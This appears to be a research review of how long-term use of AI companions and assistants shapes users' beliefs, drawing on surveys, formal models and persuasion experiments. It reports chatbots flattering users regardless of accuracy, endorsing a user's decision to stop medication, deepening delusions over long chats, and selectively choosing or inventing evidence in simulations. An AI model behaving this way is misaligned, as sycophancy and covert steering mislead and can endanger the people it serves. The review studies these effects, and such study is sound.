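# How long-term relationships with AI companions and assistants shape what people believe

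## What long-term influence means and how people use chatbots

Chatbots are computer programs that answer in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, chatbots have become part of daily life for many people. Some use them like search engines. Others return to the same chatbot for months, tell it about their work, health and marriages, and come to treat it as a friend or adviser.

In most research on chatbot persuasion, a volunteer has one conversation with an unfamiliar system about one topic and fills in a questionnaire before and after. *Talk2AI* (2026), which presents a dataset of conversations recorded in several waves, criticizes such work for often treating attitude change as a single end point rather than a process over time. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, make a similar criticism of safety testing, which mostly looks for manipulation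 within a single session. They use the term "longitudinal effects" for effects that appear, or become pronounced, only as the interaction goes on.

The open question is whether a user's shared history with a chatbot increases its influence. It might, because the user trusts a familiar chatbot more and the chatbot has more information about the user. It might also reduce the influence, if the user grows bored or learns from the chatbot's mistakes. If it does neither, one-off experiments already measure most of what matters.

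### Relational influence and its lookalikes

Relational influence is the part of a source's effect on someone's beliefs or decisions that exists only because of their shared history. In a hypothetical example, an argument would move a person's opinion by 9 points on a 0–100 scale if it came from a chatbot they had used for months, but by 6 points if the same words came from a chatbot they had never used. Relational influence is the 3-point difference. The other 6 points come from the argument itself, and a one-off experiment would detect them.

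Nobody can both receive a treatment and go without it over the same period, so researchers compare groups. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, which makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including age and gullibility. A control group gets no treatment or a neutral one, such as a chat about an unrelated subject. The news alone can shift opinions over a month, so researchers use the control group to estimate what would have happened anyway and subtract that shift. They usually give the result in percentage points (pp), which are single steps on a 0–100 scale. A move from 50 to 55 is 5 pp, and so is a move from 10 to 15.

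Several other effects can be mistaken for relational influence, including simple repetition. Someone who discusses immigration with a chatbot on thirty evenings hears thirty sets of arguments, and thirty leaflets from different senders might have changed their views just as much. A trial that compares a month of conversations with a single conversation cannot separate the two explanations, because the month adds both messages and shared history. Separating them requires another group that receives the same thirty messages from sources they have no history with.

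Emotional attachment is also easy to mistake for influence. A person can grieve when a company shuts down their chatbot even if they ignored all its answers about taxation. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had AI companions through a month of conversations with a generic chatbot, and measured attachment, dependence and the intensity of the relationship. These measures describe the bond but don't show whether it changes beliefs. Participants' perceptions of their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot, even though it wasn't designed for companionship. People in an experiment may therefore carry over part of their relationship with one chatbot to another they have never used. If they do, comparing a familiar chatbot with an unfamiliar one will understate the influence of the relationship.

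Reliance on a tool that is usually right is the hardest case to separate from the influence of the relationship itself, because a track record also builds up over time. A driver follows a navigation app because it has been right for years, but a newcomer who saw the app's error rate would have the same reason to follow it. The reason is the app's accuracy, which doesn't depend on how long the driver has used it. This suggests giving newcomers the record and testing whether long-term users still defer more. Another sign of the relationship's influence is trust that spreads to unrelated questions. A chatbot that has repaired two hundred spreadsheets has given its user good reason to trust its next formula, but much less reason to trust its advice on whether to leave a husband, so a user who defers to it there is going beyond the evidence.

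### Steering and amplification

Influence can also differ in direction. Steering moves a person towards a view they did not hold before. For example, in the 2026 paper *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, one conversation with an AI that was trying to persuade participants moved their attitudes by an average of 12.9 percentage points. When participants rated their attitudes again 5 to 10 months later, 1.9 points of that change remained. Retention is the share of the change that remains, here about a seventh.

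Amplification means strengthening or elaborating a view that the person brought to the conversation. In April 2025 a version of ChatGPT congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. The user had made the decision alone, and the reply made it seem wise. Reports of delusions that deepened over long conversations often describe the same pattern, in which the user brings a belief and the chatbot strengthens it. However, amplifying a belief is not always clearly distinct from creating a new one. If a chatbot elaborates a vague suspicion every evening for two months, the user can end up with a detailed conviction they would have found ridiculous in the first week.

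The distinction matters for how much social power an AI, or whoever controls it, could gain. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users moves each of them 2 points towards the same position. Average opinion moves 2 points, and whoever chose the position gains something close to political power. If the chatbot instead moves each user 2 points further in the direction they already lean, and users are evenly split, opinions spread apart but the average stays the same. Some of those users may be seriously harmed, but nobody has chosen the overall direction of public opinion.

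A chatbot that validated one party's supporters and stayed neutral with everyone else would shift average opinion just by amplifying what those supporters already believe. Evidence that chatbots mostly amplify existing views is therefore reassuring about social power only if they amplify all sides equally.

### Companions, assistants and why chatbots flatter

An AI companion, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a general-purpose chatbot for information, work and advice. The two categories overlap because many people also use assistants for emotional support.

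A chatbot's language model does not by itself retain anything between conversations. When a chatbot seems to remember, its software has saved earlier chats, or notes on them, and adds that text to the model's input before it produces a reply. Personalisation is the broader practice of adapting replies to stored or inferred information about the user. A user and a chatbot can have a shared history without stored memory or personalisation, because the user remembers earlier conversations whether or not the software keeps them.

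Chatbots also differ in how much they encourage users to bond with them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, use the term "relationship-seeking" for behaviour that signals personality, emotion and investment in a relationship, such as humour, professed feelings, shared confidences and claims of lived experience. They tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had an AI model score how relationship-seeking the replies were, from 1 to 10. The scores rose by almost one point a year.

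Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of accuracy. The main explanation for it is how developers train chatbots. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, human raters rank alternative answers to the same request. Developers use the rankings to build a reward model, a second program that predicts which answer a rater would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. Raters tend to like answers that confirm what they already believe or praise what they have written. The reward model reproduces this preference along with the useful ones, and the adjustment turns a slight bias among raters into a regular pattern in the chatbot's answers. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined the company's preference data and found that both raters and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer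 above a truthful one.

A small change in training can make a chatbot sycophantic, as happened with the ChatGPT version that applauded a user for abandoning medication. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Within days of the release, users reported that the chatbot praised trivial messages extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In its post-mortem, OpenAI concluded that the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

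Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically collect preferences in single, short interactions and then release the product to people who will talk to it for months. This adds to the problem, because a trait that people like at first will score well even if it later becomes tiresome or doesn't benefit them. Sycophancy is not inevitable, however. Anthropic has stated that its Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than the preceding model on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions, although these are the company's figures for its own product.

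### How many people turn to chatbots for company and advice

Before a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults about their use of AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. A third (33%) had used AI in these ways in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants accounted for 68% of this use, and products designed for companionship for only 5%. Studies of dedicated companion apps therefore cover only a small part of this use.

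American adults report less use of chatbots for emotional support. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 of them for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* reports that about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily, but only one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. The chart in Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* shows that 4% used them for companionship and 20% for medical advice. Part of the gap with the British figure must come from the questions, since the British survey combined company, social interaction and support in one item. People who sign up for a month of chatbot conversations may also be keener on chatbots than most people. In both countries, use varies greatly with age. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that the share of Americans who use chatbots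 for emotional support or advice falls from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over.

Published estimates of how many American teenagers have used AI for companionship or emotional support range from 12% to 72%, and much of the difference comes from how the survey questions were worded. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Common Sense Media, 2025) asked 1,060 teenagers about "AI companions", a term that included ChatGPT or Claude when used as one. It found that 72% had tried a companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and asked about specific purposes. It found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation, and 12% had got emotional support or advice from them.

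Newer surveys give figures that are in between or near the top. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17, and KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 90% had used a chatbot. Dir.bg's *90% от децата използват AI чатботове*, a Bulgarian news report on the same survey, gives 57% for emotional support and 58% for schoolwork, but only 12% for friendship and company. Between May and August 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, including the United States. A third of them, and half of the daily AI users, turned to AI for company, according to Playtech's *Generația Z își caută prietenii în inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report on the study.

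How often people use a chatbot is a better guide to a long-term relationship than whether they have ever tried it. The most useful survey here is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which covered 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among those who use AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, but only 13% did so at least weekly. Nearly half (49%) had asked for advice on decisions about their future.

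Common Sense Media also asked all the children whom they would turn to first. For feelings or personal problems, 5% named a chatbot, and the same share did for decisions about their future. For questions about health or the body, 12% did, and 27% of daily AI users. So for most young people a chatbot is one source of advice among several, and parents and friends still come before it. But among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% would take their feelings to a chatbot first. Of all the children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, a quarter said they sometimes feel that it understands them better than most people do.

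Usage figures show how many people could be open to relational influence, but not whether it occurs. Each kind of evidence on that question has limits. Mitchell and colleagues explain that randomised trials can isolate a cause, but typically last weeks, lose participants and involve people who know that researchers are watching. Records of real conversations show natural behaviour on a large scale, but they cannot prove what caused it, and companies hold most of them privately. Simulated users let researchers study dangerous conversations without endangering anyone, but these conversations drift away from anything a person would do. Formal models show what follows from their assumptions. Clinical reports show that something happened to a patient, but not how often it happens or whether the chatbot was to blame. Studies of spouses, advisers and therapists cover far longer histories than any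 chatbot trial, but applying them to machines is a guess.

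## Models of how influence builds up or fades

A chatbot's influence could grow over months because each conversation adds to what remains of the earlier ones' effect, because the user comes to trust the chatbot, or because its agreement and the user's beliefs reinforce each other. Its influence could also stay small because people hold on to their initial views. Short formulas can express each mechanism and show which assumption matters most. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, and even when one comes from an experiment, extrapolating it over many months is hypothetical.

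### Accumulation

Suppose a conversation shifts someone's attitude by s points, and a share r of the effect survives until the next conversation. The total shift is s + rs after the second conversation and s + rs + r²s after the third. The old contributions keep shrinking, so the total levels off. Straight after a conversation, it approaches a peak of

s / (1 − r)

This example sets s to 12.9 percentage points, the amount by which an AI moved attitudes in the one-conversation experiment described above, and assumes the person has one such conversation a month. If r = 0.4, the peak settles at 21.5 points, and three conversations bring the person close to it. If r = 0.826, the peak settles at 74 points, and a year of conversations brings the person to about 67.

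The higher value of r comes from the same experiment, in which 1.9 points remained after 5 to 10 months. If the effect shrank from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months, by the same proportion each month, r is 0.826. If the same decline took only five months, r is 0.682 and the peak is 41 points. The r for monthly conversations is lower than either figure if the decay was not steady and most of the effect disappeared in the first few weeks.

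A shift of 74 points is also impossible for anyone who starts above 26 on a 0–100 scale. A more realistic version includes saturation, which means that people who have already moved a long way move less the next time. Let M be the largest possible shift. A conversation that would move a new listener by s points moves someone who has already shifted by x points by only s(1 − x/M). The peak becomes

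s / (1 − r + sr/M)

With M = 20, the peak is about 15 points for r = 0.4 and about 18 points for r = 0.826. The table also includes a third possibility, in which later conversations only restore the effect of the first.

| Share surviving each month (r) | Peak with no limit | Peak with M = 20 | Peak if later conversations only restore the first effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22 | 15 | 13 |
| 0.682 | 41 | 17 | 13 |
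| 0.826 | 74 | 18 | 13 |

Which column applies depends on whether later conversations bring new arguments. A chatbot that makes its whole case for a tax on the first evening can only remind the user of it on the second, but one that answers the user's new objections or brings in fresh news may persuade the user further. If the total shift is limited, the choice of column matters much more than the rate of forgetting.

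These formulas have no term for the relationship, but relational influence would make s or r rise with shared history. If familiarity raised s by half, the peak for r = 0.4 would go from 21.5 to 32 points without a limit, but only from 15 to just under 20 with a limit of M = 20. Saturation could therefore hide relational influence on subjects where the user has already moved as far as they are likely to.

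Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted an accumulate-and-decay formula to the chat logs of 19 people who had delusions while using chatbots. In the formula, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will too, by an amount that decays. The user's influence on the chatbot began more than four times as strong as the chatbot's influence on the user, but it halved in about half a turn, while the chatbot's took 0.8 of a turn. Each side's influence on its own later messages took about two and a half turns to halve. These influences can still build up when the next delusional message arrives before the effect of the last one has worn off. However, the fit shows how well earlier messages predict later ones, which doesn't prove that the earlier messages caused the later ones, and half-lives measured in turns don't give a value for r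 from one month to the next.

### Learned trust

Shared history can also change how much weight the user gives to the same words. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. If the user thinks the source is right with probability q, and the source asserts the claim, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × q / (1 − q)

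With q = 70%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.58, which is a belief of 37%. With q = 95%, the same claim in the same words raises them to 4.75, or 83%. The formula assumes that the source is equally reliable whether the claim is true or false, so it doesn't fit a flatterer.

A simple way to estimate q is to count correct answers. Suppose a new user starts as if they had already seen the chatbot get 7 out of 10 answers right, then checks 50 more and finds no mistakes. The tally is now 57 out of 60, or 95%. A mistake on the next answer lowers it only to 93%, so a source with a long good record loses little trust when it later makes an error. Real people may adjust their trust faster or slower than this.

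The user could check the fifty answers but can't check most personal advice. If none of the extra trust carries over to that advice, the chatbot's assertion raises a 20% belief to 37%. If half of it carries over, q is 82.5% and the belief rises to 54%. If all of it does, the belief rises to 83%.

If a chatbot has been reliable with spreadsheets, it is reasonable to trust its personal advice somewhat more, because broad knowledge and careful reasoning help with both. But a wrong formula fails visibly, so developers can train against such errors. Advice about a quarrel is hard for anyone to check when the chatbot has heard only one side. Sycophancy is likely to be worst where raters cannot check the answer, so it is a mistake to trust the advice as much as the formulas, even for a user who has judged the chatbot's record correctly.

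Trust could also come from affection rather than from a chatbot's track record. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that users who feel close to a chatbot may find it hard to tell when to doubt its replies. They concede that direct evidence is limited, and cite an experiment by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted belief shifts on a general knowledge task better than seeing it as conscious did. That result favours learned trust, although a general knowledge task is a poor way to test the effects of affection.

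### The sycophantic loop

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a suspicion they think is 20% likely to be true, and the chatbot agrees with it five times over the following week. If the user treats the replies as independent evidence from a source that is right 70% of the time, the odds rise by a factor of (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69, and the belief reaches 94.5%. If the five replies are one opinion repeated, they should count only once, and the belief should rise to 37%. If the chatbot would have agreed with anything, its replies carry no information and the belief should stay at 20%.

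Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot produces examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know the examples were produced this way and treats them as evidence from the world. Users become steadily more confident in the hypotheses they stated, but the average belief across all users does not change.

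The numbers above can illustrate how a chatbot can amplify beliefs without steering them, so that the average doesn't move. In this example, many users each start out 20% confident in a claim. A fifth of them say it is true and the rest say it is false, and the chatbot gives each user evidence that supports what they said 70% of the time. After one exchange, confidence has risen to about 37% for 38% of the users and fallen to about 10% for the other 62%, and the average is still 20%. If the exchanges go on long enough, a fifth of the users become certain that the claim is true and the rest become certain that it is false.

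Batista and Griffiths also tested the idea on 557 people, who had three rounds to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each round, participants told a chatbot their guess and received another sequence. When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, close to the 8.4% with a version told to confirm their guesses. The ordinary chatbot also raised participants' confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic ones. The median participant finished in under six minutes, so this kind of false confirmation doesn't require a relationship.

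#### Delusional spirals in simulated users

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer conversations. The simulated user is Bayesian, so she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and she starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question. In each round, she states one of the two answers as her opinion, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. In an impartial reply, it passes on one of them at random. In a sycophantic reply, it passes on whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, inventing evidence if necessary.

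Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies, π, from 0 to 1. At each level they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many ended in a spiral, meaning that the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. A user who believes the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each reply in favour of an answer, so she reaches 99% once replies favouring the false answer outnumber those favouring the true one by twelve. Spirals almost never occurred at π = 0 but occurred in half of the conversations at π = 1. Even π = 0.1 produced significantly more spirals than an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, there were fewer spirals at every level, which suggests that the feedback between user and chatbot is itself a cause.

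Stopping the chatbot from inventing things reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them, because it could still choose which facts to mention. When two pieces of evidence are available, at least one supports the false answer in 64% of rounds, so a flattering chatbot can back the user's mistake with a true fact in those rounds. An impartial reply supports the false answer in only 40%.

The other remedy was to tell the user about sycophancy. This informed user estimates π from the chatbot's replies as she tries to answer the question, so their shared history can reduce its influence on her. She spiralled much less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declined from 0.6 upwards, where the flattery became easy to detect. When Chandra and colleagues combined both remedies, a sycophantic chatbot limited to true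 statements misled informed users more often than one that could make things up. They suspect that selective truths are harder to detect.

The "ideal Bayesian" of the title needs qualifying, because the uninformed user is certain that the chatbot is impartial and no reply can change her mind about that. The informed user is stronger evidence that ideal reasoners can spiral, but the remedies sometimes reduce her risk to only slightly above the risk with an impartial chatbot. Both users also get all their evidence from the chatbot for 100 rounds, with no friend or newspaper to contradict it. On the other hand, Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people noticed a chatbot's flattery and welcomed it, and those people would be less safe than the informed user. The simulations show that a spiral doesn't require irrationality or mental illness, but they cannot measure how common spirals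 are.

#### Feedback between user and chatbot

Dohnány and colleagues, a group of psychiatrists and AI researchers, call the same loop "bidirectional belief amplification". In their account, the user's confirmation bias and tendency to see the chatbot as a person combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and adaptation to earlier messages. As the bond deepens, the user may also see less of the people who would have disagreed.

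Researchers simulated 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One played an employee whose team had not invited them to lunch, with varying levels of paranoia, and the other played the chatbot. A third copy rated the paranoia of each message from 1 to 10. The chatbot's paranoia predicted the paranoia of the user's next message (coefficient 0.374), and the user's paranoia predicted that of the chatbot's reply (0.450), even after controlling for each side's own earlier paranoia.

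Even when both coefficients are positive, paranoia may fade rather than spiral. Suppose, for illustration, that each side also keeps a fraction *a* of its own previous paranoia. A sudden rise in paranoia then fades if *a* + √(0.374 × 0.450) is less than 1, which requires *a* to be below about 0.59, and grows if *a* is above that threshold. The simulated user was also a language model, and the prompts set the chatbot's manner, from paranoid to inquisitive. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is informative about how GPT-4o-mini adapts, but much less so about people.

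*Folie à deux* is the psychiatric name for a delusion that one person passes on to another. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that applying the term to chatbots is more figurative than accurate, because a chatbot isn't insane. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) also treats the term as a metaphor, since the chatbot has no delusion to pass on and the beliefs take shape during the conversation.

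In their review, Augustin and colleagues propose an "amplification spiral" with three components: the chatbot copies the user's vocabulary and sentence structure, builds content around the user's personal history and ideas, and validates what the user says without testing it against reality. A study they cite of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o found that the chatbot adapted its language mostly at the start, while users converged on it gradually, so the user's side of the process may take time. Augustin and colleagues have separate evidence for each component, but they describe the combination as a hypothesis and write that no reported case has established causation. They give no formula, so the framework doesn't predict how fast a spiral should develop. They also say it cannot explain why only a minority of users are affected.

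#### Drift in the chatbot's stated views

The loop can strengthen over time only if the chatbot's replies change as the history grows. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked language models the same questions before and after giving them more text to process. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of moral and safety questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 24.9%. When the other model used information to persuade it, GPT-5's figure rose to 72.7%. Without any debate or persuasion, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading long texts, although the six models tested changed only 2% to 11% after doing their own web research. In the persuasion trials, the models' stated positions changed mostly in the first few rounds, while their choices in practical tasks kept changing.

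These models were from 2025, and their conversation partner was a machine with an opposing view. Two other studies come closer to testing a chatbot that remembers its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that a stored profile of the user increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect in GPT-5.1. Past conversations without a profile had smaller effects, of 2% to 12% in the three models affected.

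*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares 14 models and reaches a similar result. A one-paragraph profile placed just before the question increased inappropriate agreement the most, while a long technical conversation slightly reduced it. What the software has stored about the user therefore seems to matter more than the length of the conversation history. If so, a chatbot with a memory could agree too readily from the start of a new conversation. However, the researchers wrote the contexts in advance, so they did not test whether users and chatbots reinforce each other over time.

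### Anchored mutual influence

A different tradition treats influence as averaging. In the model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person repeatedly replaces their view with a weighted average of their own and other people's. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added an anchor, so that people keep some permanent weight on the view they started with. For one user and one chatbot, the rule is

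next view = a × starting view + (1 − a) × [(1 − w) × current view + w × chatbot's view]

where a is the strength of the anchor and w is the weight on the chatbot. Take a user at 30 on a 0–100 scale, a chatbot that stays at 70, and w = 0.2. With no anchor, the first conversation moves the user 8 points, and in the end they reach 70. With a = 0.1 the first conversation moves them 7.2 points and they settle at about 56. With a = 0.3 it moves them 5.6 points and they settle at about 43. A one-off experiment would find three rather similar people, although their long-term shifts are 40, 26 and 13 points.

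If the chatbot's view stays fixed, this model is the same as the accumulation formula, with the pull of the user's old view in place of forgetting. The results differ when the chatbot's view also changes. If the chatbot has no anchor and averages its position with the user's, both end up at the user's starting point, so an extremely sycophantic chatbot cannot steer the user.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 Americans either read a statement or debate a chatbot that took the opposite side on a controversial topic. Over at least ten minutes, the chatbot's position moved 1.2 points on a 5-point scale, and the distance between the two sides fell from 3.5 to 1.7. People who debated the chatbot changed only 0.12 points more than those who read a statement, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The chatbot's shift and the difference between the two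 groups of people were both slightly larger (1.46 and 0.18 points) when the chatbot had information about the user.

Jiang and colleagues counted movement in either direction, so their results only tentatively suggest a firmly anchored person and a weakly anchored machine. Even the readers changed by 0.75 points on average, and that much random variation could hide a small shift towards the chatbot.

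Averaging also cannot produce a view more extreme than both of the views that went into it, so it cannot describe a delusion that grows during a conversation. It may suit familiar political questions, on which most people have an anchor, better than a new and private suspicion.

### Predictions that data could refute

If influence accumulates and r is 0.4 for monthly conversations, the effect on a user should reach 94% of its peak by the third conversation and grow almost no further. If r is 0.826 and there is no saturation, the effect after a year should be about five times that of the first conversation. If users in a trial heard new arguments each month and the effect did not grow, that would refute the version without saturation. If a familiar chatbot had more effect than a series of unfamiliar ones with the same messages, accumulation could not be the whole explanation.

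If learned trust explains a companion's influence, that influence should depend on how accurate the companion has been. It should fall when users discover errors, and long-term users should defer no more than newcomers who have seen the companion's record. If deference grows even when nobody checks the companion's claims, that would count against this explanation.

The sycophantic loop should push people's opinions further apart while barely changing the average. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to a sycophantic or an impartial chatbot for several weeks. If opinions spread equally in both groups, sycophancy is not driving the change. More surprisingly, Chandra and colleagues' model predicts that among people who know about flattery, a moderately sycophantic chatbot should mislead more of them than an extremely sycophantic one.

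A user anchored to their starting view should settle somewhere between that view and the chatbot's, then drift back after the conversations stop. Without an anchor, the user's view should stay where the last conversation left it, but most of the 12.9-point effect faded, which is evidence against this version. Both averaging models would be wrong if users ended up with more extreme views than both they and the chatbot held at the start.

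## Experiments with one conversation and a later follow-up

Experiments with an unfamiliar chatbot provide a baseline for measuring how a relationship changes an AI's influence. A participant rates a statement, chats with an AI that the researchers have told to argue for it, and rates the statement again, while a control group has a neutral chat. Some researchers contact everyone again weeks or months later and ask for a third rating, which shows how much of the effect lasts without further chats.

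### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text, for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, and instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade mainly by providing information.

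The AI moved opinions more than any group of human persuaders did, by 4.6 to 8.2 percentage points. Compared with a neutral chat, 132 randomly recruited online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, and the 87 best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people moved them by 7.2. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, moved them by 6.9. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 after helping to choose the issues and doing about eight hours of paid research.

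Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved to 9.7 points, which was still 4.1 points below the AI.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect,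 and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing errors, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

If the number of claims is what persuades people, a chatbot doesn't need a relationship with them to be persuasive. Other results from the same experiments suggest that brief rapport adds little. Most of the human persuaders' conversations relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. But the researchers didn't vary the number of claims independently of the length and speed of the replies, so they cannot be sure that the claims themselves persuaded people. The effects of rapport built in 14 minutes are also weak evidence about the effects of months of familiarity.

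In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

The researchers invited all the participants to a follow-up survey in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again. Over 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), which is the decline used in the accumulation examples. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI retained 14% of its effect and the humans 5%, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the true shares could be the same. The remaining shift of 1.9 points is small, although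 it came from a quarter-hour conversation many months earlier.

The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. Participants received another £1 and could again donate some of it, but neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their decision. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the original experiments but not for the follow-up, which they analysed with the same statistical models.

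### How quickly the effect fades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. One month later, the researchers re-contacted people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

If an effect lost 60% of its remaining size every month, only 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten, but 14% remained in the 2026 follow-up. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the loss happens in the first few weeks and that a small remainder then fades slowly. For monthly conversations, a retention rate of 0.4 in the accumulation formula is therefore more plausible than the higher values.

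Changes in feelings towards political opponents can fade even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 1,104 Democrats chat for five minutes with a bot that played a typical Republican or with one that debated cats and dogs. The Republican bot raised their warmth towards Republicans by 9.75 points on a 0–100 scale. A week later the difference was 1.03 points and no longer statistically significant. Averages are misleading here because many participants gave ratings at or near zero. In an analysis of ranks, about 21% of the effect remained after a week.

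Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied a chatbot's party and its opinion separately in conversations with 1,983 Americans. Among people whose chatbot agreed with them, the gap between how warmly they felt toward each party ended up 5.3 points smaller if the chatbot was from the opposing party than if it was from their own. At least four weeks later, this effect and all but one of the other effects on polarisation had disappeared.

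Three other studies found little or no fading after about two weeks. One of them, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), measured how readily 400 people accept that they might be wrong, and the effect after 14 days was 102% of the immediate one. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgements that was slightly larger after two weeks. That study had about 50 participants and its follow-up result only just reached significance, so it is weak evidence that the effect grew.

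The third study, Sevi and Mekik's *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, also compared disagreement with agreement. GPT-4 challenged, reinforced or neutrally discussed the political views of 1,293 adults. Challenging people's views lowered their confidence in them by about 4 points, and the effect was still present 10 to 21 days later. Reinforcing their views raised confidence less reliably. One agreeable conversation may do little to strengthen political views that people have often heard others endorse, so this result doesn't rule out that agreement amplifies newer or more private beliefs.

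The best-known example of a lasting effect concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against what they had written in a three-round conversation that lasted 8.4 minutes on average. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group. It had not changed significantly again ten days or two months later, and the estimated difference between the ratings at two months and those straight after the conversation was 0.03 points. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

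In September 2026, Costello and colleagues corrected the study's data, which lowered the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The reduction in the corrected summary is still about 20% and still lasted two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original analysis.

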